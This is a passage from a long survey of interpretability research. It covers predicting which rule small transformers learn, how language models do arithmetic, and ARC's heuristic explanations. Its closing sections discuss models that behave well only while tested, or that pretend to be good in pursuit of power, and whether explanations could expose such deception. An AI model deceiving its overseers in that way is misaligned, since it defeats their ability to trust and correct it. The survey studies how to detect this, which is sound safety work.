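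The models' answers to the new strings formed three clusters. Models in the first accepted nearly every string, as the counting rule requires. Models in the second rejected most strings. The nesting rule requires rejecting all of them, which only three of the 270 models did, so most "nesting" models follow the rule only approximately. The third cluster contained 18 models that rejected about 55% of the strings and gave almost identical answers. They accepted a string exactly when it began with an opening parenthesis.

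This first-symbol heuristic would get about a quarter of the ordinary strings wrong, so these 18 models can't have been relying on it there. All of them had one layer and no weight decay. One-layer models that ended up counting often seemed to pass through a first-symbol phase earlier in training. Li and colleagues infer that the heuristic is left over from that phase, that the models learn to suppress it on ordinary strings, and that weight decay normally removes it. They did not locate it in the weights, but their explanation fits the timing of the phase and the effect of weight decay. Testing a model on familiar data can therefore miss an abandoned heuristic that still determines its answers on new data.

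### Attention heads that track violations

An attention head gives each token a set of weights that determine how much information the token takes from itself and from each token before it. These models answer at a marker placed after the last parenthesis, so the researchers looked at the weights from that marker. They say that a head tracks nesting on a string if every violation gets more weight than every other symbol, or if every violation gets less. They call a head hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other symbols.

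Nearly all hierarchical heads are either violation-detecting or sign-matching. Violation-detecting heads give more weight to the violations. Sign-matching heads do so only if the string's final running count is negative, and otherwise give more weight to the other symbols.

Models that had a hierarchical head when processing ordinary strings usually applied the nesting rule to the new ones. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the new strings. But 32% of the models that rejected more than half had no such head. No model had a hierarchical head in its first layer, which fits the finding that one-layer models never learned nesting.

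In a revised version of the paper, the researchers also made predictions for models they had set aside. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen nesting model ranks above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Prediction based on | New models, familiar settings | New models, new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
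| Depth, number of heads, weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

An engineer who had already trained similar models with the same combination of depth and weight decay could predict the rule better from those settings than from the heads. When the combination was unfamiliar, the settings were almost useless, but the heads still helped. The engineer could also use the heads to distinguish between models trained with the same settings whenever those models behaved differently.

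The general statistics include how concentrated a head's attention is and how much of it falls near the end of the string. They do not use the running count, yet they predicted the rule slightly better than the heads did. The advantage of the heads is that a person can see why they might be related to nesting, but this did not make the predictions more accurate.

The researchers repeated the test on 79 larger transformers, each with about 19 million weights, that turn English statements into questions. For example, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model can form this question by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance," where moving the first auxiliary produces the ungrammatical "Doesn't my dog who sing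 does dance?"

This time the sign was a head in the first three layers that put more than 20% of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80% of ordinary sentences. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% favoured the main-clause rule on new sentences. The published figures imply that about 40% of the other 20 models also did. The head is informative but far from decisive, and predictions based on it scored 0.76 on held-out models.

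### Ablating the heads

If hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, disabling them should make a model reject fewer of the new strings. Li and colleagues flattened the attention in every head, so that each token weighted all the tokens available to it equally. As expected, models with violation-detecting heads then rejected a smaller share of the new strings, but models with sign-matching heads rejected a larger share. Sign-matching heads seemed to interfere with nesting, even though they were about as strongly associated with it as violation-detecting heads were.

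The result held when the researchers ablated one head at a time and when they replaced each head's attention with its average pattern. Sign-matching heads were more common in models with weight decay, so they are probably not leftovers like the first-symbol heuristic. Li and colleagues suggest these heads are either a side effect of learning to check nesting or a part that malfunctions on new strings.

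However, the reversal appears only when the researchers classify heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they classify heads by their behaviour on ordinary strings, as a forecaster would have to, ablation tends to lower the rejection rate in models with either type of head. The two classifications differ because a quarter of the heads that match signs on ordinary strings become violation detectors on the new ones. The experiment therefore shows that a head can be associated with a rule and still work against it, but the heads used for the forecasts may well have helped overall.

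Ablation also affected ordinary and new strings very differently. Flattening all the attention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average but often changed the answers to new strings substantially. Across models, the two effects had a correlation of only 0.24. This may be partly because accuracy on ordinary strings barely changed, which left little variation to correlate. Still, testing a mechanism only on familiar data can mislead, because a head that seems dispensable there may matter a great deal on other data. Li and colleagues suggest that models have backup mechanisms that work on ordinary strings but become unreliable on new ones.

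In the question-forming models, ablating the heads changed the average preference for the main-clause rule by less than one percentage point. This looks like another case of a sign that predicts a rule without helping to carry it out. But by Li and colleagues' argument, the lack of an effect is weak evidence, since a backup could have taken over. The sign-matching heads are the stronger case because ablating them had an effect in the opposite direction.

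### Whether a forecast needs a cause

Researchers usually test a description of a network's internals by intervening on the network. Li and colleagues propose that a description can also be justified by predicting what the model does with unseen inputs, much as a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. An early workshop version, *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), presented the results as a challenge to the idea that only intervention can explain a model's behaviour.

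A hierarchical head may reliably predict that a model applies the nesting rule among models trained in one way, but predict it poorly among models trained in another, just as grass may predict cows in only some sets of photographs. The test with new settings checks for this, and the score fell from 0.85 to 0.73. Some of the drop is probably because that test had to leave out the one-layer models, which have no hierarchical heads and are easy to classify.

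Causal descriptions can also fail when the data change. Lee and colleagues describe a feature that controlled whether a model refused requests in chat-formatted text but did not carry over to ordinary web text. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* compared models with simplified versions of themselves. It found that the simplified versions were generally less faithful to the originals on out-of-distribution data, and that some generalised better than the originals did.

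Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed evidence for relying on causes in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They predicted which individual answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion weights, would be correct. One of their five tasks gives the model a sentence such as "Then, Anna and Tom were working at the office. Tom decided to give a book to" and asks for the name that isn't repeated. Earlier research suggests that models first determine whether the answer is the first or second name, then copy the name in that position.

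Huang and colleagues first found where the model represents the position. They took pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly and copied the activations along certain directions from one prompt into the other. They trained the choice of directions until the answer changed as the two-step account predicts. For example, if the copied activations represent "second" and the receiving prompt mentions Maria and then Paul, the model should answer "Paul".

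A method called counterfactual simulation uses the same operation to judge new answers. It copies the position from a new prompt into many prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. If the answers change as expected, the model has probably worked out the position in the usual way, and the method predicts that the model's answer to the new prompt is correct. The method needs no examples of wrong answers, but it must run the model many times for each prediction.

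The researchers compared this method with the model's confidence in its answer and with a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. They tested each method on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, before and after changes that should not affect the solution. Each score is the probability that the method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one. The confidence score in the table is the best of several versions.

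| Task and prompts | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence | Probe on the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepeated name, familiar prompts | 0.999 | 0.935 | 0.822 |
| Unrepeated name, names in Chinese | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Is a price within a range, familiar prompts | 0.907 | 0.804 | 0.955 |
| Is a price within a range, new currency symbol | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Multiple choice, familiar format | 0.785 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
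| Multiple choice, misleading extra option | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |

The probe on prices did best on familiar prompts, but its score fell to 0.627 when the currency symbol changed. Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of ten tests on changed prompts, and Huang and colleagues report that it improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. In another test, the model named the country of a city after seeing two examples from one country. Its accuracy was 89% when the examples came from Vietnam and 72% when they came from Suriname. The confidence score fell from 0.93 to 0.74 between these cases, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

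This is strong evidence that, within one model, features that help produce an answer predict whether it is right better under distribution shift than features that only correlate with right answers. But not every feature with a causal role is a good predictor. In the same study, some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer when copied, but were poor predictors of whether it was right. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early steps correctly even when it later makes a mistake.

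The method also requires knowing how the model solves the task. For the multiple-choice questions, which cover subjects from algebra to law, the researchers knew only how the model selects an option, and the method's advantage over confidence was small.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Huang and colleagues examine a model's activity on each new prompt to judge its answer to that prompt. Li and colleagues attempt the harder task of examining only familiar strings and predicting which rule the model will apply to all the new ones. They can calibrate this prediction only because they have hundreds of similar models. It is not clear that a causal test on familiar strings would have done better, because ablation on those strings revealed little about the new ones.

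In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) also compared whole models, and their results favour causal descriptions. For each class of picture, they extracted a circuit, the small set of connected neurons that produces the answer. A model scored well if the circuit for each class stayed similar between, for example, photographs and sketches, and if different classes had different circuits. Among 48 image classifiers, this score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with out-of-distribution accuracy, compared with 0.58 for the best of three standard measures of activation similarity. However, part of the new score's advantage could come from treating each class separately, which the other measures largely don't do, rather than from being causal.

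### Steering training towards one rule

Predicting which rule a model has learned does not explain why it learned that rule. Wang and Murfet developed patterning, a method of choosing training data to produce a desired internal change in a model. They used the parenthesis task to test whether patterning could control whether a model learns the counting rule or the nesting rule.

Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so the loss cannot separate them. The theory behind the method describes an idealised learner that, between two solutions with equal loss, prefers the simpler one. It measures complexity by the local learning coefficient λ, which is low if many changes to the weights leave the loss almost the same. After n examples, and ignoring smaller terms,

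log (odds of nesting over counting) ≈ (λ_counting − λ_nesting) · log n

With a million examples and a difference of 0.5, the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of nesting. Real training doesn't work exactly like this learner, and Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the resemblance is a hypothesis.

Susceptibilities estimate how extra weight on each training string would change λ for models that count and models that check nesting. Two kinds of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings are properly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, as in "(())))", and extra weight on them should make the nesting models more complex. "Almost equal" strings have two parentheses too many of one kind, and their running count of opening minus closing parentheses is below zero more often than above it, as in ")))(". Extra weight on these should make the counting models more complex. Both rules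 reject both kinds of string, so adding them to the training data gives no direct evidence for one rule over the other.

The researchers trained 100 new models on each of three datasets. With the original data, the models rejected an average of 31% of the strings that satisfy only the counting rule. With extra almost-nested strings, the average fell to 0.4%, and all 100 models learned to count. With extra almost-equal strings, the average rose to 49.7%.

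The effect of the almost-nested strings is good evidence for the method, because most people would expect training on them to teach nesting. Measurements of λ agreed with the explanation, since λ rose for models that check nesting and hardly changed for models that count. The almost-equal strings lowered λ for both rules instead of raising it for counting, but they lowered it more for nesting, which still favoured that rule.

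The experiment also shows a limit of searching training data for exceptions to a shortcut. None of the three datasets contains a string that contradicts the counting rule, yet the share of models that learned the rule varied greatly.

### From parentheses to large models

Li and colleagues had two known rules, a test that separates them, and 270 models to compare, while a company that trains one large model has none of these. The researchers also expect single attention heads to matter less as models grow, which would make a sign like the hierarchical head harder to find.

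de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, tried a version of the idea that doesn't require knowing the rule. They gave 13 language models, with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, additions and subtractions in figures and in words. The median accuracy was 87.4% in figures, 36.4% in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. For each model, they estimated which 1% of its neurons contributed most to its answers in figures, and measured how much it used the same neurons for problems in words.

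Models whose neurons for digits and English words overlapped more were more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and too weak to be statistically reliable for Italian. On single problems, the measure predicted wrong answers better than right ones. A model's answer in words was almost always wrong when it hardly used its neurons for digits, and more likely to be right, though still not reliably so, when it did use them.

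In the one model where de Varda and colleagues compared the two, the model's uncertainty about its next token often predicted correctness better than the neurons did. It explained slightly more of the variation in correctness in English (11.9% against 11.0%) and far more in Spanish (20.4% against 5.3%). The neurons still added some information. But the researchers don't know what these neurons compute, so the result is a warning score that doesn't provide a rule for working out the next failure.

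*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools that read activations help predict a model's behaviour outside artificial tasks. The researchers collected unexpected behaviours, such as a coding mistake caused by misleading variable names, and measured whether edits to the prompt changed them. They then asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict the effect of each edit. It did no better with any of three activation-reading tools than with the transcript alone.

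The tools' output usually included descriptions of both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a claim that one caused the other. Most of the behaviours were simple, and their likely causes were already visible in the transcript, so the tools could add little. Karvonen and colleagues don't rule out that the tools would be more useful for subtler behaviour, such as a model deceiving its users. But they recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as suggestive until an experiment confirms them.

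## Arithmetic by many small numeric rules

The researchers who studied the parenthesis networks started with two candidate rules, but Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) started with none when they studied how language models do arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, they concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", thousands of neurons that each implement a small rule such as "the result is between 150 and 180". Other researchers, working partly with the same models, describe the same skill as a compact algorithm.

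### Finding the neurons

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, the model that multiplied common numbers more accurately than rare ones. They used problems like "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300. Each number, including the answer, was a single token, so the models had to answer in one step. Llama3-8B got 95% of the problems right.

To find the parts that matter, the researchers ran the model on 226 − 68 but replaced one part's activations with those from another problem, such as 21 + 17. If the part matters, 158 should become less probable and 38 more probable. With P for the probabilities before the replacement and P* for those after it, they measured

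effect = ½ · [ (P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158) ]

A replacement that triples the probability of 38 and halves that of 158 has an effect of ½ · (2 + 1) = 1.5.

In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copied the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt. From about layer 16 of 32, blocks of neurons at that position then raised the probability of the right answer. When the researchers set all but about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those layers to their average activations, the model kept most of its performance. This left 3,200 important neurons for each of the four operations.

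### Matching a neuron to a rule

The researchers plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers, and many of the plots showed stripes, bands or grids. They used these patterns to list types of rules. A rule can require that one of the numbers, or the result, lies in a certain range, leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number, or has certain digits, such as a 5 in the tens place. Two other types require that the two numbers are equal or, for division, that the result is one of a small set of values.

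A program then compared every neuron with every rule. One rule, for example, covers subtractions with a result from 150 to 180. Of the 45,451 subtractions with numbers up to 300 and no negative result, 4,216 fit this rule. To test a neuron against it, the program took the 4,216 problems on which the neuron most raised the score of the right answer, and counted how many had a result in the range. If at least 60% did, the neuron counted as following the rule. For rules about only one of the numbers, the program chose the problems by the neuron's activation alone.

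In Llama3-8B, 91% of the important neurons matched at least one rule. A match to a broad rule is weaker evidence than a match to a narrow one, because a neuron that responded at random would score about 50% on the rule "the first number is even", not far below the threshold, but only about 9% on the range rule.

Each neuron adds a little to the scores of certain answers, and the answer with the highest total wins. Here is a simplified version for 226 − 68, using the range rule of a real neuron and three other rules of the types on the list:

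| Possible answer | From 150 to 180 | Even | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 when divided by 3 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| 152 | yes | yes | no | yes | 3 |
| 168 | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 |
| 188 | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 157 | yes | no | no | no | 1 |

Only 158 satisfies all four rules, though each rule alone also allows other numbers. Without the range rule, 158 would tie with 188. It would still be the only match without the rule about even numbers, because any number that ends in 8 is even.

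### Disabling the rules

When Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons that followed one rule, accuracy on the problems covered by that rule fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. They also listed the rules that apply to a given problem and disabled the neurons that follow those rules most closely. This lowered accuracy far more than disabling the same number of neurons from rules that don't apply.

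These tests are better evidence than the plots because they show that the rules predict which problems a neuron matters for. The partial drop in the first test is expected if several rules support each answer. It also occurs because some neurons stay inactive on problems that their rule covers.

To find out when the rules appear, the researchers examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 of its training, the first with good arithmetic, to step 143,000. Some of the final rules were already present at step 23,000, and more appeared gradually. At every stage, disabling 25 of the relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method, unlike in the parenthesis networks, which abandoned a first-symbol heuristic. The finished Pythia model got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, and a more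 capable model may have developed differently.

In a comparison of 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong, the wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, so a shortage of rules does not explain the errors. Those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total, either because they were less active or because they promoted other numbers. The difference was small, and calculating it requires knowing the right answer and running the model on the problem, so it can explain errors only after they occur.

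### Adding by turning a dial

A neuron can respond to results ending in 8 only if the network has already worked out part of the result. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) applied the same matching procedure to addition in Llama-3-8B and found rules about the result more than three times as often as rules about the numbers being added. The list of rules describes when these neurons are active but not how the network works out the part of the result they respond to.

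Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed an answer for GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, using sums of numbers up to 99. They found that the activations for a number a are close to a combination of a itself and its positions on four circles, with periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The position on each circle is

( cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) )

The circle with period 10 works like a clock face with ten hours, on which 4, 14 and 24 share a position. Each step is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 8 is at 288. Adding the angles gives 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144. That is the position of 4, the last digit of 6 + 8 = 14. The other circles give the sum's remainders after division by 2, 5 and 100 in the same way.

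A network could add angles by using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this step. They did find that the important neurons in GPT-J respond periodically. When they replaced the inputs to these neurons with fitted waves, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. They accept that adding angles may be only one of several methods a model uses together.

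In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced the step to 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group's outputs add up to a vector that points to the right position on that group's circle. Disabling the 28 neurons lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other neurons in the layer lowered it only to 86%.

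The same neurons help answer questions such as which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. When Feucht and colleagues copied activations from this question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. Language models represent the months on a circle of twelve, but this model apparently doesn't use that circle to add. For many questions that it got wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, the copied activations still gave the correct sum, here 30, so the mistake came in turning the sum into a month.

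Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the company's summary of this work, explains why the smaller circles are useful alongside the one with period 100. The numbers 16, 17 and 18 lie very close together on the large circle, so a separate signal for odd and even helps to tell them apart. When Feucht and colleagues disabled the two neurons with period 2, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours.

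### Where the two accounts conflict

Much of the dispute is about the level of description. If a researcher looks only at the problems where a neuron responds most strongly, a neuron whose response repeats every ten numbers will seem to follow a rule about the last digit, and one with a long period will seem to follow a rule about a range. Feucht and colleagues describe a neuron that multiplies two signals when the model adds hours to a time of day. One signal is active when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the other when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five. Nikankin and colleagues would list these as two remainder rules, but their product is also one piece of a sum on the circle with period 5.

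The two accounts also emphasise different layers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J build up the sum and layers 19 to 27 mostly turn it into an answer. Many of the rule neurons in late layers may therefore be helping to output a sum that the model has already computed.

The two accounts do conflict in places. Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron that favours multiples of 8, such as 192 and 384, which doesn't correspond to any of the periods in the other account. They regard the periodic features as only part of a larger mechanism, and some results from the other account's supporters agree with this. Feucht and colleagues had to make the circles ten times their normal size to steer the model's answers, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the circles for the sum had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the two older models. But Nikankin and colleagues also call the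 heuristics independent of one another, which is hard to reconcile with groups of neurons whose outputs combine so neatly.

Naganna and colleagues cite another account, with two parallel paths, one for rough size and one for exact detail. For 36 + 59, the first path might indicate a number near 92 and the second a number ending in 5, which together give 95. This resembles both a vote between a range rule and a digit rule and a combination of a large circle and a small one. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits, and confirmed by intervention that they affect the answer. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (April 2026) still described a unified account as an open problem.

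### Other formats and longer numbers

Naganna and colleagues tested whether the rule neurons also work when the same problem appears in numerals, as a word problem or as Python code. In three Llama models, a shared set of neurons was important in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in words or code but not in numerals, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. In Llama-3-8B, this corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications.

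They conclude that the failures come from how active the shared neurons are, rather than from a separate mechanism for each format. The result shows that the model can use these neurons in either format. But late-layer neurons carry much of the answer, so copying their activations may correct the output regardless of what went wrong earlier.

Rules learned for results below 1,000 give no reason to expect the model to succeed on longer numbers. Circles generalize better within their range, because they handle every pair of numbers in the same way, whether or not the pair occurred in training. Beyond that range, different numbers share a position. On a circle with period 100, for example, 14 and 114 do, and when Feucht and colleagues copied activations from questions about months into addition problems, the model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14. A longer answer also takes several tokens,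 and neither account explains how the model would carry from one token to the next.

*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes that a model predicts carries with a simple rule that looks only one column ahead. The model needs such a rule because it writes the leftmost digit first, before it has added the columns to the right. In 147 + 291, the tens digits add up to 13, so the model correctly predicts a carry and starts its answer with 4. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to only 9, so it predicts no carry and starts with 3. The right answer is 402, because a carry from the units raises the 9 to 10. The rule also implies that models will do much worse when adding three or more numbers, because carries are then harder to predict, and the study's experiments supported this.

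Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, found similar mistakes in much larger models. They asked the models to add two numbers of 1 to 100 digits each and write only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, except when Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 63% of GPT-5's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In one, the model misaligned the digits. In the other, which they call a close carry error, it carried from a column that added up to 9 or failed to carry from one that added up to 10, such as the tens column of 147 + 255 (4 + 5 plus the carried 1).

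Close carry errors seemed to occur independently, each with the same probability p. The chance of getting through a sum with n close carries is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1% and a problem has 20 close carries, the model has an 82% chance of getting them all right. An engineer can make this forecast before the model sees the problem by counting the close carries, without knowing anything about the neurons. The models date from 2025, so the error rates are out of date.

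A steady decline of this kind doesn't rule out an algorithm, since a person who carries correctly 99% of the time would show the same pattern. A sudden collapse is harder to explain by occasional slips. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) reports that models were nearly perfect at adding numbers of the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer numbers. Six remedies from earlier work often extended the range of lengths the models could handle, but none removed the collapse.

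They compare this with a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who imagined an operation called "quus" that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If someone has only added numbers below 57, their past answers can't show which operation they were using. The two parenthesis rules posed the same problem because they agreed on every training string.

A model may also change its method as numbers get longer. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested a formula that predicts how accuracy falls with length if the method stays the same. The formula fitted two models but failed completely for Gemini Pro. When the prompt made Gemini Pro follow a fixed digit-by-digit procedure, the formula fitted it too. If Gemini Pro does switch methods, a complete account of how it adds short numbers could still be wrong about long ones.

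## Separating facts about the data from facts about the computation

People found the explanations of arithmetic in language models by studying plots of neurons and circles. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on making future AI systems serve human interests, wants explanations that a computer program can find and use, even if they are as large as the network and no person can read them.

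A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appeared together in its training text, and nothing inside the model explains why they did. ARC calls a fact like this, which an explanation of the model must take as given, an empirical regularity. The entries of an n-gram table and the modes of a data distribution are natural candidates. But if the list of given facts grows too long, it could include the behaviour that the explanation was meant to account for.

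### Best guesses instead of proofs

ARC wants to predict what a network will do in situations that nobody has tested. A mathematical proof would be the safest way, but ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proofs won't work for large networks. It draws on work by Jason Gross and others, who proved several lower bounds on the accuracy of a small transformer that picks the largest of a few numbers. One proof checks every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a very long time. At the other extreme, a proof that the accuracy is at least 0% is short but useless. In between, shorter proofs give weaker guarantees. A proof has to allow for the worst that any interaction between parts of the network could do, even if it makes no difference in practice, and these allowances add up.

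A heuristic explanation gives a best guess rather than a proven bound. (The term is unrelated to heuristics like "grass means cow".) It treats the parts of a calculation as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a relation between them. For example, treating the digits of π as random leads to the guess that a tenth of them are zeros, and anyone who finds a pattern in the digits can revise that guess. For the small transformer, ARC wrote a heuristic explanation that roughly follows one of the proofs but estimates the awkward interactions instead of bounding them. Its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

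Another of ARC's examples shows how a guess should change. The task is to estimate the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the twenty square roots from √101 to √120. Before any calculation, the best guess is 20 × 4.5 = 90. The sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5, so the guess rises to 90.5. Someone who treated that digit as a typical sample would guess 20 × 5 = 100.

ARC calls the first kind of reasoning mechanistic. It has no formal definition of the word, but Michael Winer of ARC, in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), gives the working rule of never assuming that behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have. The rule is meant for models that might behave well only while someone is testing them, since such a model would pass any number of sampled tests.

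### Counting the surprise that is left

ARC measures the quality of an explanation in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a coin landing heads carries one bit. The total for an explanation is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

The first part counts the free choices in the explanation, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour would still be if you knew only the explanation.

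ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight yes-or-no inputs. The two halves of the circuit receive the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs "true" for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
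| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half is an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each "true" is like a coin toss and takes one bit to encode. An OR gate outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs, so noticing it reduces each case to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. Noticing the pattern of NOT gates hardly shortens the total, because the pattern takes 15 more bits to state and saves about the same number. Its value becomes clear only in the last row, where the two patterns together mean that one half always outputs the opposite of the other, and "something or its opposite" is always true.

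The last explanation is a proof, though in general the best explanation doesn't have to be one. ARC built the circuit by choosing one half at random and making the other half a negated copy of it, so there was almost certainly nothing more to find.

Under the same accounting, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network that has stored a list of unrelated facts, as long as no other explanation has a lower total. One line of the table could then be that "Obama" follows "Barack".

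### Matolcsi's objection

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had come to doubt its plans. In 2025 he published a series of critical posts, which ARC recommends to readers who want to understand the objections. He thought the project was most likely to fail because of empirical regularities.

He accepts that "Obama" after "Barack" needs no further explanation. A full explanation would have to cover the 2008 election and everything that led to it, none of which is inside the network. But anyone who takes some facts as given has to say which ones. Suppose a model behaves well in every test where the prompt asks it to. An explanation that takes this as given, as another fact rooted in the training data, doesn't help with safety, because it would be the same for a model that only pretends to be good.

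ARC's approach at the time was to avoid drawing a line between facts about the data and facts about the computation. A program would search for explanations under a fixed budget of computation, guided by a score for how much each part of the behaviour mattered, so that it would reach the important parts before the budget ran out. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could define such a score. He gives the example of a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. A search that favours better explanations might therefore use up its budget rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model never used. Because there is no limit to how many explanations of this kind it could look for, the search might never reach the part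 of the network where deception could be hidden.

If a model behaves well in tests because it has the goal of gaining power and has inferred that pretending helps, the score would need to reward the search for splitting that behaviour into the goal and the inference. Nobody had a language for explanations that would keep "Obama" whole but split the good behaviour in this way.

One response was that training already solves a similar problem. A network memorises "Obama" but compresses text about falling fruit into something more general, without explicit instructions to do either, because both lower the loss. A well-chosen score for explanations might work the same way. The comparison is weak, though, because training only has to produce a model that performs well, which a scheming model can do. The search for explanations would have to uncover the scheming even when doing so improves no prediction,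 while ignoring countless other details that don't improve predictions either.

Another proposal was to avoid real data by having a second network generate the inputs from random numbers, which would turn every question about the first network into pure mathematics. But the generator has to learn from real data, so the unexplained facts would move into it. An ARC researcher who discussed this with Matolcsi conceded that no realistic safety application could avoid the question of empirical regularities.

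### ARC's reply in 2026

In 2026, a researcher who had recently returned to ARC replied under Matolcsi's essay, giving up part of the position the essay had criticised. In 2025, ARC thought that an explanation might have to take some facts about a computation as given, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. That was worrying because if an explanation can take the queen's value as given, it is hard to see why it can't do the same with a model's honesty.

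ARC now holds that an explanation may take as given only facts about data from an unknown source, and must account for everything purely computational. Chess is a closed system, so an explanation of a chess program should make it possible to calculate how much losing the queen lowers the program's chance of beating a particular opponent, more accurately than by playing out games.

A program would learn facts about the data the way networks do, by adjusting a flexible model until it predicts well, though ARC would have it predict various intermediate quantities instead of the raw data. These facts include ones about the tools an AI system uses. "When I type a sum into the calculator, the answer is right" is a fact about the system's surroundings, and no one could establish it by studying the system's weights. The program still has to choose which facts to learn, so Matolcsi's worry about where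 to direct effort still applies. ARC proposes learning whatever is needed to predict the network's loss, reasoning that this should include anything the network could have learned from its own training.

ARC relies on a preference for simple facts to keep good behaviour off the list of given facts. "Obama follows Barack" is simple enough for a tiny part of a model's weights to represent. "This model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself, because stating it exactly requires a description of the model. The data could in principle come from a process that throws out every input on which the model would misbehave, but no sensible learning method would arrive at such a contrived hypothesis.

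This division is reasonable. For the cow classifier, counting is the right way to learn how many grass photographs show a cow, but under ARC's rule, we have to derive from the weights that the network answers "cow" whenever there is grass. A network that had only memorised good answers to a fixed set of test questions would be harder to explain this way, because the simplest account of it might be a list of those answers. That list would give no reason to expect good answers to other questions, and we should not expect them from such a network.

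Winer gives another reason to trust samples of data more than samples of behaviour. Training has shaped the model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has shaped nature that way. The argument is weaker for text, some of which comes from people or AI systems with a motive to mislead.

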